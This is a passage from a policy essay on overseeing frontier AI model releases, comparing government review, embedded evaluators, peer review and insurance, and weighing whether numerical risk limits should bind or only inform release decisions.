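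An insurer has a different motive for estimating the risk accurately, because it loses money if it sets the premium too low. It could also use the results of peer review, as the mutual insurer of American nuclear plants has done with INPO's ratings. But an insurer has little reason to study losses far beyond what its policy covers, and a limit on catastrophes mainly concerns those losses.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Power to stop a release |
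|---|---|---|---|
| Government review | Independent of the developer's money | Too few specialists | Strong, if the law provides it |
| Embedded evaluators | See training and internal use directly | May depend on the company | Only through the company or a regulator |
| Peer review | Reviewers know the technology | Rivals may protect secrets or each other | Mostly pressure from other members |
| Insurance | Insurer pays for its own mistakes | Cover too small for catastrophes | Indirect, if the law requires cover |

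The most promising combination seems to be embedded evaluators whom a public body chooses and pays, with government officials making the final decision. Peer review could supply expertise that the officials lack, and insurance could improve estimates of ordinary losses.

### Whether the limit should decide or only inform

Supporters of binding limits can reasonably reply that, however poor the estimates are, someone will still decide whether to release the model, and a company under commercial pressure can always find reasons to override a limit that is only advisory. A binding limit on the mean risk estimate would put the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is in the best position to reduce it. It would also apply equally to competitors, so a careful company would not lose business by stopping.

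People who think limits should only inform decisions can reply that a binding limit works only if estimates are accurate enough to tell most safe models from dangerous ones. If estimates are off by a factor of 100, a strict limit will block many useful models, while a dangerous model may pass and gain official approval. Developers would also put some effort that could have gone into safeguards into lowering their estimates. Even British nuclear inspectors, who have decades of data on components, use their numerical limits mainly as a guide.

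The second position is stronger today for loss of control, because there is no incident record that could correct a bad estimate. Reviewers should consider the estimate, but they should base the decision on the whole safety case, along with firm requirements such as isolation and the ability to stop a run. For common forms of misuse, such as ransomware, a limit could start to determine decisions sooner, because incident data can reveal badly wrong estimates. In a sensible first version, an independent estimate above the limit would block the release unless the developer showed that the estimate was too high, but an estimate below the limit would not be enough for approval.
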